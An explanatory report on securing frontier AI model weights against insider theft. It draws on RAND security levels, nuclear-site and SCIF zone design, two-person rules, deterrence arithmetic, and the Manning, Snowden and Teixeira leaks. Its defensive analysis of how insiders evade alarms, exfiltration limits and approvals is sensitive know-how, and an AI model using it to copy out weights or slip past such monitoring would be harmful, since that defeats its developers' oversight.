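# Security zones and insider theft of frontier AI model weights

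## What model weights are, who could steal them from inside, and how zones work

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind runs a very large body of text through the model, and a training program gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that text well. The developer then saves the numbers in one or more files. Anyone who has those files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and outside its controls. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, therefore keep the weights in restricted parts of their networks and limit who can reach them. Outsiders may attack these defenses over the internet. Insiders pose a different problem because the company has already given them some access, and most security controls are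 designed to keep outsiders out.

### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the most widely used study of how to protect frontier weights, puts their size in the terabytes, based on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. The study comes from the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation. The size of a model's weights is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one occupies, so a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. A thief can shrink the file by rounding the numbers, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality.

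Larger weights take longer to steal. Copying two terabytes out takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to create this kind of delay, so that covert exfiltration (moving data out of its permitted location without permission) would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

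A thief mostly saves the cost of training. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, excluding salaries and infrastructure. Running a finished model costs far less, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) on RAND's 2024 figure. RAND named only two further requirements: the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. A file of this size needs a group of specialised chips rather than a laptop, and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the study's first-named author, added some skill in machine learning to these requirements and called them all "fairly small potatoes"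 compared with producing the weights.

Nevo worried more about losing control of the model. A developer can monitor what customers ask a model and cut them off, but it can do neither with a copy running on someone else's machines. A thief can also briefly retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Rodriguez objected that a newer model soon overtakes the stolen one. Nevo agreed that this matters for economic competition between countries, though he thought a theft could still give the thief years of advantage. It matters much less for abuse, because a model that can help someone do serious harm can still do so after a better one comes out.

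### Why RAND thought weights the easier thing to guard

RAND argues for concentrating on the weights because they are valuable and bulky, and few people need to hold them. An architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many people need to know it because researchers try to improve it and engineers try to make it run faster. Most people who use the weights only need to query the model or train it further. They can do this without reading the numbers, so a company can put a narrow software interface between staff and the file.

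*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, reaches the same view by examining techniques and design knowledge rather than weights. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some of it could be learned from an overheard phone call. It may be worth more to a well-equipped rival than any single model, since it helps the rival build the next one.

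RAND's judgement is comparative, and it depends on the company having gathered its copies of the weights in a few places. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. A model that serves paying customers around the clock also has to stay reachable from the internet in some form, which rules out the simplest protection, a machine with no connection.

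### Four kinds of insider

An insider is a person with authorised access (an employee, contractor, partner or auditor) who misuses it by choice, under pressure or through carelessness. Because these causes differ, a measure that stops one kind of insider may have no effect on another.

A volunteer is an insider who decides alone to steal something, for money, ambition or conviction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the nearest public example from the industry, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets. He took hardware designs and software rather than model weights.

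A recruited or coerced employee joins the company honestly, and someone else later gives them a motive to steal. For example, a systems administrator's parents might live abroad and receive a visit from the local security service, and a week later he copies a file he has no reason to open. A background check at hiring would not have caught him, or an employee who was later bribed, because the motive did not exist yet.

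A foreign state may also get its own agent hired. *AI Security Priorities* mentions deceptive remote-hiring schemes, in which an applicant with a false identity passes video interviews and then works from home on a company laptop. A check at hiring could help, but the paper says the commercial background checks that most technology companies use are insufficient.

A careless employee can leak information without meaning any harm. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes two accidental leaks at Anthropic in March of that year. A wrong setting in the company's content management system made information about its unreleased model Mythos Preview public, and later that month the company exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, though neither leak involved weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts worried a good deal about careless leaks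 through conference talks and conversations at social events, because technical controls do little to prevent them.

Real cases are not always easy to classify. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. No court has yet tested the allegation, and Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the complaint contains no explanation of why he wanted the recordings.

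An outsider using an employee's stolen password or laptop is not an insider, but the two can look identical in a log because the system records the employee's name either way. Some defences work only against the outsider. A hardware security key, a small device that an employee must physically hold to log in, stops most people who have only a password, but not the employee who owns it. Other defences work against both because they restrict what the account can do, whoever is using it. RAND used this point to argue for insider controls. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on companies' safety claims, warns that many attackers can hack an insider, so a company that leaves insiders out of its security standard is also exposed to many outsiders.

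The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read the full weights. In Nevo's example, a company gives 50 employees this access, and its chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each one. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent (Nevo said 37), so the chance of at least one leak is about 64 per cent. With ten employees, it falls to about 18 per cent.

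The 98 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. If the true chance of betrayal is one in a thousand, 50 readers produce a leak about 5 per cent of the time. Employees also don't act independently, since one grievance or one foreign recruiter may influence several of them at once. But for any given level of trust, each additional reader still raises the risk. A company can also cut the number of readers on its own, without first learning to judge character.

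### Zones, and a researcher who walks through three of them

A zone is a physical area or part of a network with one set of rules for who and what may enter, act inside and leave. Its perimeter is where those rules begin to apply, such as a wall with a guarded door or a gateway that all traffic must pass through. Companies usually nest zones, with the strictest in the middle.

Two principles govern permissions inside the zones. Least privilege means that each person and program gets only the permissions their work requires. Need to know means that people get access to information only when their task requires it, and rank or clearance alone is not enough. Under this rule, even a chief executive should not have access to the weights, because the job does not require it. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not expose the asset. This works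 only if the layers fail independently, since a second door adds no protection against someone whose badge opens both.

A hypothetical company has an office, a research network and a set of weight servers. Most of its controls are ones that RAND recommends. A researcher there wants to know whether extra training would make the newest model better at chemistry.

At the office entrance, a badge reader checks whether an employee is on the list of current staff. Visitors sign a log and use a separate guest network. This boundary establishes little more than that she works for the company. Once inside, she can read email, go to meetings and use the model much as a customer would.

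To enter the research network, the researcher logs in with her hardware key from a company-managed laptop, and the gateway checks her identity, her machine and her project membership. A recruiter at the next desk could get through the front door but not into this network. The zone holds code and earlier results, and the researcher prepares her training data there.

An employee who wants to train a model never logs in to the weight servers. She sends a job to a program inside that zone, which loads the weights, runs the training and returns test scores and some sample answers. The boundary checks whether her role allows this type of job and, for sensitive jobs, whether a second person has approved it. It also checks what comes back. It can let a few megabytes of scores through, but it should raise an alarm at two terabytes of any data.

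Now suppose that she means to steal the model. Her badge, laptop, key and project membership all work because the company issued them to her, so the two outer boundaries offer almost no protection against her. Most of the protection comes from the innermost boundary, where the interface has no command for copying the file, a colleague has to agree, and there is a limit on what can leave. The administrator who maintains that interface is even harder to stop, because his job includes changing the rules that are supposed to stop him. Someone else therefore has to review his changes.

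### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

To specify how strong such boundaries should be, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five Security Levels (SL) by the class of attacker that a system at each level should stop.

| Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Security Level meant to stop it |
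|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4 |
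| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | SL5 |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most or all of the operations in its class. It makes a weaker claim for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

The study also lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. One category, human intelligence, has five vectors: bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, "organizational leverage attacks" and "organizationally approved access". Insiders have more options than those five, as RAND pointed out. An employee can also plug in a hidden device or find a second, less protected copy of the weights,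 but RAND lists those attacks under other categories.

SL3 is the first level meant to protect against insiders. RAND left them out of the threat model for SL2, though it said in the same passage that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3's added controls include reducing the number of people with access to the weights and running a formal insider threat programme. SL4 adds isolated storage for the weights.

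SL3 claims to stop OC3 insiders, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher acting with modest means. It does not claim to stop OC4 operations, and RAND counts human intelligence gathering among the professions involved in those. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service can draw on that service's money, training and equipment, so two of the four kinds of insider, the recruited and the placed, can fall outside what SL3 claims to stop.

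All of these ratings come from expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats. The interviewees disagreed widely about how feasible human intelligence attacks are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that addressing it deserves significant effort.

### Where companies stand

Companies seldom state their security level, so most of the assessments below are estimates by informed observers. When RAND (2024) announced its study in May 2024, it said that none of its priority measures, including insider threat programmes, was widely used. A year later Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group preparing for SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few had begun parts of SL4 and some were much lower. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*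 puts OpenAI slightly above SL2, also as a guess, and treats Google DeepMind's statement that it has implemented SL2 as credible.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a footnote in which DeepMind says it aligns its security levels with RAND's goals and principles, but not with the concrete measures RAND lists. Two companies could therefore claim the same level and have quite different controls.

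*Closing the AI Security Gap*, which gives the latest and most favourable of these estimates, rates frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, with a few SL4 measures at Anthropic. An incident from April 2026, described in the same essay, casts some doubt on that rating. An unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Reaching the model is not the same as copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to secure contractors' access. Nobody rates the industry at SL5, the top of the scale, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach it.

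The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It evidently does not count leaks such as those of models from Meta and Mistral, which RAND noted in 2024. This record is only somewhat reassuring, because RAND observed that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Several of its interviewees from national security also said that the public never hears of the great majority of them.

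## Nuclear sites and secure government rooms: how graded zones are designed

AI companies have had weights worth stealing for only a few years, but nuclear operators and intelligence agencies have kept dangerous material and secrets in nested zones for decades. They publish much of their guidance, which covers what belongs in each zone, how quickly guards must arrive, and how to manage the risk from staff who are authorized to enter.

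### The nested areas of a nuclear site

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, advises states on protecting nuclear material. Its advice is not binding, but experts from member states help write it. The IAEA's 2018 guide, *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, covers sabotage that releases radiation and the theft of material for a nuclear bomb, which is the closer parallel to stealing model weights.

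Operators sort nuclear material into three categories by how useful it would be to someone building a bomb. Category I, the most dangerous, includes two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium. Each category has its own area, and the stricter areas lie inside the less strict ones.

| Area | What it holds | Protection that begins there |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access area | The whole facility, including any Category III material | Control over who enters, a means of detecting intruders, and a response |
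| Protected area | Category II material | A physical barrier at the perimeter, searches for prohibited items, and a permanently staffed alarm station |
| Inner area | Category I material, in a hardened room or enclosure | Further barriers and alarms, and tests at least once a year that include exercises such as mock attacks |
| Vital area | Equipment or material that a saboteur could use to cause a serious release of radiation | Its own barriers and alarms, also inside the protected area |

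The requirements are cumulative, so Category I material also gets every protection required for the lower categories. *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a set of workshop materials on the same guidance, calls this the graded approach and defines it as protection in proportion to the potential consequences of a malicious act.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Reactor Access Zones* describes a similar plan at American power reactors. The outermost land often has a visitor centre and boat ramps that anyone can use. Two parallel fences generally surround the protected area, with intrusion sensors at the inner one, and the vital areas have a further level of control. Fewer people may pass each successive entrance, so an operator can use slow, thorough checks near the centre that would cause long queues at the front gate.

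The IAEA also asks for balance, meaning that protection should be comparably effective on every route an attacker could take. A thick vault door adds little if he can cut through the wall beside it. Sensors should also differ, so that a trick that defeats one will set off the next and a gust of wind does not trigger them all.

### Rooms for secret intelligence

A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) is a room or building that the US government has accredited for handling its most restricted intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (May 2010), required all SCIFs to meet one set of physical and technical requirements, so agencies could use each other's rooms without inspecting them again.

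The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) defines a secure room's perimeter to include its floor, ceiling, walls, doors and windows. Builders must attach the walls, floor and ceiling solidly to each other and ensure that anyone who breaks through leaves visible evidence, even above a false ceiling. Rooms where people discuss secrets need soundproofing. Nobody may bring in a radio transmitter without approval, and further rules restrict portable electronic devices. The construction plans also need protection, and US companies normally have to do the work with citizens or lawful permanent residents.

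While people are working inside a SCIF, an automated entry system must combine at least two technologies, such as a badge and a PIN. In a small facility, staff may rely on recognising each other instead. Neither method is secure enough for an empty SCIF, so the last person out must lock the entrance by stronger means.

An intrusion detection system covers the room, and how quickly responders must reach it depends on how the occupants store secret material. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that adapts ICD 705 for AI companies, gives limits of 5 minutes for open storage, where the material may be left outside containers, and 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock it in government-approved containers before they leave.

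The Intelligence Community allows longer response times and less demanding construction for rooms inside the United States that have an extra layer of security around them, since that layer makes it more likely that someone will notice an intruder before he reaches the room. Where a SCIF shares space with another kind of secret programme, the stricter of the two sets of rules applies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) warn that a manufacturer may advertise a prefabricated room as built to SCIF standards when it is not, so the accrediting official has to check.

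### Why an alarm has to come early

The gap between 5 and 15 minutes makes sense because a locked container takes time to open. An alarm helps only if responders can reach the intruder before he finishes. Security engineers call this timely detection.

The IAEA sets out the idea as two timelines, one for the attacker's remaining tasks and one for the response. The response timeline begins when a sensor first detects the attacker. Any delay before that point is "of no value", in the IAEA's words, because nobody is on the way yet. A wall that takes ten minutes to cut through gives the guards those ten minutes only if the sensor is in front of it. The IAEA therefore suggests placing barriers immediately after sensors.

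Checking the alarm takes up some of the response time. When a sensor activates, the system sends a signal to the alarm station, where a person works out whether the cause is an intruder or something else, such as an animal. The IAEA counts an intruder as detected only after this check.

Take a site with three layers whose guards need five minutes from the first signal to reach the intruder.

| Layer | Chance of detecting an intruder | Time he still needs afterwards | Can guards arrive in time? |
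|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 12 minutes | Yes |
| Building door | 0.7 | 7 minutes | Yes |
| Vault | 0.9 | 3 minutes | No |

Only detection at the fence or the door gives the guards time to interrupt the intruder. He gets past both unnoticed with probability 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, so the guards have an 85 per cent chance of interrupting him. The vault sensor, the best on the site, does not change this figure. It raises the chance of detecting him at some point to 98.5 per cent, but in most of the extra cases the guards arrive two minutes after he has finished.

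The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If whatever defeats the door sensor also tends to defeat the fence sensor, the true figure could be as low as 70 per cent. Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight, so the IAEA treats interrupting an attacker and stopping him as separate steps.

Now suppose the intruder works at the site and his badge opens both the gate and the building. The sensors at the fence and the door record an ordinary arrival. The vault sensor still goes off nine times out of ten, but by then he needs only three more minutes and the response takes five, so the chance of interrupting him falls from 85 per cent to zero.

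The operator has to station guards closer or slow the insider down after he reaches the vault, because better sensors cannot fix this problem. Guards would stop him 90 per cent of the time if they could arrive in two minutes, or if locks inside the vault delayed him for another three minutes. The IAEA similarly suggests locking the equipment itself, which delays even someone who is allowed to enter the room, especially if others watch the room continuously.

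The IAEA notes that engineers developed the method for use against outside attackers, and it covers insiders more fully in a separate guide, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*. A timeline can represent what the agency calls abrupt theft, in which an insider takes everything at once. It works badly for protracted theft, in which the insider removes small amounts over days or weeks, because each trip is short and looks like normal work.

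### When theft does not pay

Zones can also deter attacks. The IAEA says deterrence works when a potential attacker thinks success is too unlikely or the consequences for him too severe. A simple model shows how much detection deterrence requires.

Suppose a thief gains G if he escapes and loses C if he is caught, and let p be the chance that he is caught. His average gain from the theft is (1 − p)G − pC, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + C).

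With a penalty of 4, deterring the theft of an item worth 1 to the thief takes a capture rate of 1/5, or 20 per cent. For an item worth 16, the rate is 16/20, or 80 per cent. Inner zones hold the items worth most to a thief, so they need much more detection than the outer ones. Raising the penalty instead is seldom practical, because courts and legislatures set sentences, and the penalty would have to rise from 4 to 64 to deter the larger theft at a capture rate of 20 per cent.

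G is what the thief expects to gain, which may be far less than the owner would lose. An employee who copies a model gains only what a buyer will pay for it, however much it cost to train. And p is the thief's own estimate, so a very good detection system that nobody knows about will catch thieves but not deter them.

The model works best for a volunteer who wants money and has a career and a home to lose. It breaks down for several other insiders:

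- A coerced employee is also punished for refusing. If refusal costs him T, the threshold becomes (G + T)/(G + C). Once the threat against his family is worse than the prison sentence, this figure exceeds 1, and even certain capture would not deter him.
- An ideological insider may think that the cause outweighs any sentence, which makes G enormous and pushes the threshold towards 100 per cent. He may even want a public trial.
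- Someone who can leave the country may never face the penalty. If there is only one chance in four that it reaches him, a penalty of 4 is worth 1, and the thresholds rise from 20 and 80 per cent to 50 and about 94 per cent. A foreign agent whose employer has arranged his escape is in this position from his first day.

The model does not apply to careless employees at all, because they never weigh up whether to steal. For all these people, an organisation has to rely on making the act difficult or stopping it midway.

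### Where to spend, what to show and how strict to be

No site can afford maximum protection everywhere, so designers have to choose between strengthening the perimeter and strengthening the core. In the example above, increasing the fence's detection rate from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the chance of interrupting an outsider from 85 to 97 per cent, but the chance of interrupting an insider would stay at zero. Adding three minutes of delay inside the vault would raise the chance to 98.5 per cent for the outsider and 90 per cent for the insider. If the two upgrades cost the same, the added delay is the better purchase.

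Strengthening the core is the better choice here because the guards are only five minutes away. If they needed half an hour, three more minutes of delay at the vault would make no difference, and the operator would need earlier warning or closer guards. A perimeter also protects everything inside it, including staff, plans and equipment that nobody has thought to put in the vault. Strict inner zones also burden the people who work there, who go through the checks several times a day.

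Designers also have to decide how much of the protection should be visible. Guards on patrol, bright lights and barred windows may discourage an attacker, but the IAEA calls this effect difficult, if not impossible, to measure. It also warns that visible measures may be easier to attack. Insiders make the choice harder because they learn the layout anyway. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that monitoring exists but keep its thresholds and timing secret. The IAEA similarly recommends random human surveillance because an attacker cannot plan around a patrol whose timing he does not know.

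The IAEA warns that staff may find ways round security measures that make it hard to do their jobs. A strict check can therefore catch fewer thefts than a milder one. In a hypothetical example, a strict check that would catch 95 per cent of thefts if always followed, but which staff follow only 60 per cent of the time, catches about 57 per cent. A milder check that would catch 80 per cent, and which staff follow 95 per cent of the time, catches 76 per cent. The 57 per cent figure may be too high, because a thief can choose to act on a day when colleagues are skipping the check.

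Designers can avoid some of this if they learn how people work before they write the rules. The IAEA recommends doing so early, ideally before construction, when moving a door or a workbench is cheap.

### The two-person rule

An insider's badge gets them through the outer layers, so the best protection at the core is often another person. The two-person rule requires two authorised people for a sensitive action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this dual authorization, and Thiergart and colleagues reproduce its definition as a mechanism that executes only after two authorised individuals approve.

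In the weaker form of the two-person rule, two people must be present and watch each other. Each serves as a sensor at the centre of the site, where the IAEA already counts observation by co-workers as a way of detecting insiders. But a colleague who only watches, like the vault alarm, may raise the alert with three minutes left. In the stronger form, each person holds something the action needs, such as one of two keys or half of a password. If the second person refuses, the theft cannot begin, so preventing it does not depend on how quickly the guards arrive.

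Collusion defeats both forms. Suppose that one employee in a hundred would help to steal, and that employees decide independently. The chance that two people picked at random are both willing is one in 10,000. But if a thief can choose a partner from 49 colleagues, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one would agree. He runs a risk each time he asks, but the protection is still much weaker when he picks his partner than when pairs are assigned at random. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to reduce collusion.

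The two-person rule more often fails because approval becomes routine. Someone who approves forty requests a day, all of them genuine, has little reason to read the forty-first carefully. If she examines one request in ten, the rule will catch at most one bad request in ten, even though the log shows two names for every request. The second person must also understand the work well enough to recognise a wrong action, and must feel free to refuse. The IAEA lists authority over other people among an insider's advantages, alongside access and knowledge. A manager, for example, can ask a junior colleague to sign without explaining why.

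NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on immediate action. Any exception for emergencies creates another gap, because it gives an insider a reason to cause an emergency or claim that one exists.

### What nuclear insiders have done

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, collects failures of this kind from nuclear and other high-security organisations and lists the mistakes to avoid. These include assuming that traitors exist only in other organisations, that background checks will find them, that colleagues will read the warning signs correctly, that insiders never conspire and that staff follow the security rules. In one of its cases, two bodyguards of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi acted together to murder her in 1984, so having one guard watch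 the other would not have protected her.

Bunn and Sagan's cases show that each of these assumptions has failed in at least one organisation that took security seriously, which is a good reason not to let a whole design depend on any one of them. The cases cannot show how often the assumptions hold, because they include only failures. An organisation whose background checks worked, for example, would have had no incident to study.

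The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* reports that insiders committed or helped with nearly all the nuclear thefts and acts of sabotage whose circumstances are known. This may well mean that fences work, because if they keep outsiders out, most of the people who can still commit these crimes are those allowed inside.

The best-known nuclear theft by an insider was at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, in 1992. Leonid Smirnov, an employee, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. He kept the thefts within the losses that the plant's accounts allowed for in normal processing. The police arrested him by chance before he had found a buyer. He later explained his method to the television programme *Frontline*.

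Smirnov stole gradually, and no single removal would have looked serious. A plant that processes 100 kilograms of material a month and accepts an unexplained loss of one per cent can lose a kilogram every month without anyone investigating. To catch such a thief, the plant has to add up small discrepancies over long periods and check whether they all go in the same direction, since ordinary measurement errors should partly cancel out.

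Vetting has a mixed record too. In 2014 someone inside the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium drained the lubricant from its turbine. The sabotage shut the plant for months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Nautilus Institute described the culprit as still unidentified. The investigation also revealed that a man the plant had cleared to enter its vital areas had left almost two years earlier to fight for the Islamic State. He had nothing to do with the sabotage, but his clearance raised serious doubts about the screening. Since the Cold War, the United States has run reliability programmes for people who handle nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats* calls these programmes imperfect, citing cleared soldiers and civilians who went on to steal, spy or kill.

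### Uranium and files

Several features of the nuclear model apply to weights. A company can grade its zones by the harm a theft would cause, put its alarms ahead of its barriers, and require a second person at the core. Smirnov's method also applies, since an employee could send out a large file in small pieces over several weeks. The greatest difference is that a thief who copies a file leaves the original behind.

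Nuclear operators can detect a theft after it happens because material is missing. The IAEA describes regular inventories, exit searches and radiation screening, followed by a rapid emergency count if anyone suspects a loss. Smirnov left a shortfall in the plant's stock that tighter accounting could have found. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an AI company that checked its files every night would find nothing missing, even if a rival had held a copy for a year. The company has to detect the copying or the movement of the data, or wait for the stolen model to turn up somewhere.

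A copy is also much harder to recover. Police who catch a uranium thief may recover the uranium, and in the model of deterrence above, he loses his gain when caught. A thief who has already sent the file to a buyer and been paid may keep his gain even if he goes to prison. His average return is then G − pC, and the threshold becomes G/C. With a penalty of 4, deterring a theft worth 1 now requires a capture rate of 25 per cent instead of 20. A theft worth 16 would require 400 per cent, so no capture rate would deter it. Identifying the thief afterwards does little to protect the most valuable files, so the company has to stop the copy before it is complete.

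Weights are also harder to keep in one place than nuclear material. A plant can hold its Category I material in a single vault, but a company that serves a model from several data centres has a full copy in each, and every copy needs its own inner zone. A thief will target the least protected copy, according to the IAEA's principle of balance.

Responding is easier for the company than for a nuclear site, because software can cut a connection within seconds, while a guard may have to cross the site. If the response in the earlier example took one minute instead of five, the vault alarm would be early enough, and the chance of interrupting the insider would rise from zero to 90 per cent. A limit on outgoing data also delays the insider by making copying take longer. However, an automatic cut-off interrupts honest staff whenever the alarm is wrong.

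The state, rather than the operator, assesses the threat to a nuclear site, sets the security requirements and licenses the site. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries that include nuclear power. They found that oversight bodies created these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. A company that copies the fences and the vault but has no outside regulator can still relax the rules when they slow its work.

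A SCIF is a closer comparison for model weights than a plutonium vault, because it protects information, which a spy can photograph and leave in the safe. The requirement that a break-in leave visible marks helps the owners learn that someone has been inside. But the alarm system is designed to detect unauthorised entry, so it will not go off when a cleared analyst copies a document during working hours.

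## Manning, Snowden and Teixeira: insider leaks from classified networks

Between 2010 and 2023, three Americans with security clearances took large or very sensitive collections of documents out of secure government facilities. Chelsea Manning was a soldier, Edward Snowden a contractor and Jack Teixeira an airman in the National Guard. All three had valid badges and accounts, so they didn't have to break in, and passing through the doors would not have set off an alarm.

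Investigators found similar problems in each case. The leakers had access to more classified material than their jobs required, and they could remove it without anyone checking. People around them had noticed something wrong but did too little or nothing about it.

### Three people with clearances

In early 2010 Manning was a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. She studied local threats for her brigade using a network that the Defense and State Departments shared for secret information. She sent more than 700,000 documents to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked material, including field reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 diplomatic cables. In 2013 a court-martial convicted her on most charges, some of them under the Espionage Act, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy. The judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted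 most of the sentence in 2017.

Snowden worked for companies under contract to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). In March 2012 he moved to an NSA site in Hawaii as a systems administrator for Dell, where he sometimes moved large numbers of files between servers for other staff. The committee dates his first mass download to 12 July 2012 and says he took about 1.5 million documents in total. They came from the NSA's internal network and a top-secret network that several agencies share. A year after arriving in Hawaii, he became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and gained access to more documents. In May 2013 he asked for two weeks of medical leave and flew to Hong Kong,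 and then to Russia. He has not stood trial.

Teixeira was 21 when the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He belonged to the 102nd Intelligence Wing, at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod. Task & Purpose gives his post as "cyber transport systems journeyman", meaning he helped maintain communications networks. He needed a top-secret clearance because of what those networks carried, though he was not an analyst. From early 2022 he shared classified intelligence with a group on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that it included material on Russia's war in Ukraine. He pleaded guilty to six counts in 2024, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years.

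### Access wider than the job

Manning's brigade needed to know about militias around Baghdad, but anyone with an account on the secret network could open the State Department's database of cables from embassies worldwide. One of the first documents WikiLeaks published from her was a cable from Reykjavik about Iceland's banking dispute. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators had criticised agencies for keeping intelligence from each other, and the government had deliberately widened access in response. The State Department disconnected the database from the network in late 2010. This ended the unnecessary access, but it also cut off soldiers who had a good reason to read the cables.

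An administrator is harder to restrict. Snowden's job required him to move other people's files, and the permissions that let him do so also let him read them. The committee found that he searched colleagues' personal network drives beyond what his work required, including those of people involved in deciding whether to hire him for another job. He also asked several colleagues for their login credentials to reach material his own account couldn't access. One of these colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned.

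Snowden then used the stolen documents to try to gain more access. They included the test for a job in the NSA's hacking unit, along with the answers. He passed the test and was offered the job, but turned it down because he thought the pay was too low.

Teixeira had access for a similar reason, since he needed an account on the top-secret network to maintain it. The Air Force Inspector General found that his unit also encouraged support staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, and judged that these briefings told technicians more than they needed to know. The briefings also made it harder for a colleague to challenge a technician who was reading intelligence reports, because the unit had invited technicians to take an interest.

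Two of the three leakers were technicians who had to maintain the systems but did not need to understand what was on them, much like the administrators of an AI company's weight servers.

### How the documents left

Manning copied files onto rewritable discs and carried them out of a secure workroom. Soldiers there often brought in discs of music and films, so Manning's drew no attention. Snowden also used removable media. The set-up of his workstation left a gap in the NSA's controls, and the committee found no evidence that the agency knew about it. Teixeira at first typed out passages from documents he had read. Later he took printed documents home and photographed them. The Inspector General found that nobody monitored what staff printed on the night shift, and that the unit had no rules for handling printed material.

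The committee named three fairly simple changes that would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he could take:

- detecting the misuse of automated download tools
- physically disabling removable media on the machines of staff who did not need it
- requiring a second person for any transfer to removable media.

The committee compiled this list already knowing which route Snowden had taken. But at least one item should have been obvious by 2012. Manning had also used an automated download tool to collect the diplomatic cables, and prosecutors had presented the evidence at a hearing in December 2011, seven months before Snowden's first mass download.

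The NSA had alerts for unusual network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not set them off. If he had spread 1.5 million documents evenly over the ten months before his leave, he would have taken nearly 5,000 a day. That would have stood out for most employees, but his job already involved moving large amounts of data between servers, so the extra copying looked routine. An alarm that compares people with their own normal behaviour is therefore weakest for the staff who have the most access.

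Teixeira, by contrast, accessed documents slowly. Prosecutors said he opened hundreds of classified documents that he had no need to see, or perhaps one or two a day over roughly 15 months. No sensible limit on volume would catch that, and a limit on outgoing data would not detect paper carried out in a bag.

An AI company's model weights are so large that stealing them would be more like Snowden's bulk copying of files, while a description of a new training technique is short enough to carry out on paper, as Teixeira did with printed documents.

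### What colleagues noticed

The warnings about Manning concerned her state of mind. In December 2009 she overturned a table during a counselling session. A senior sergeant in her section wrote memoranda about her instability, but he did not send them to the commander, and the unit was short of analysts. She kept her access until May 2010, when she struck another soldier. By then WikiLeaks already had most of the documents. Her supervisors had good reason to act for her own sake, but the warnings were not clear signs of a leak, because many soldiers in distress never take a document.

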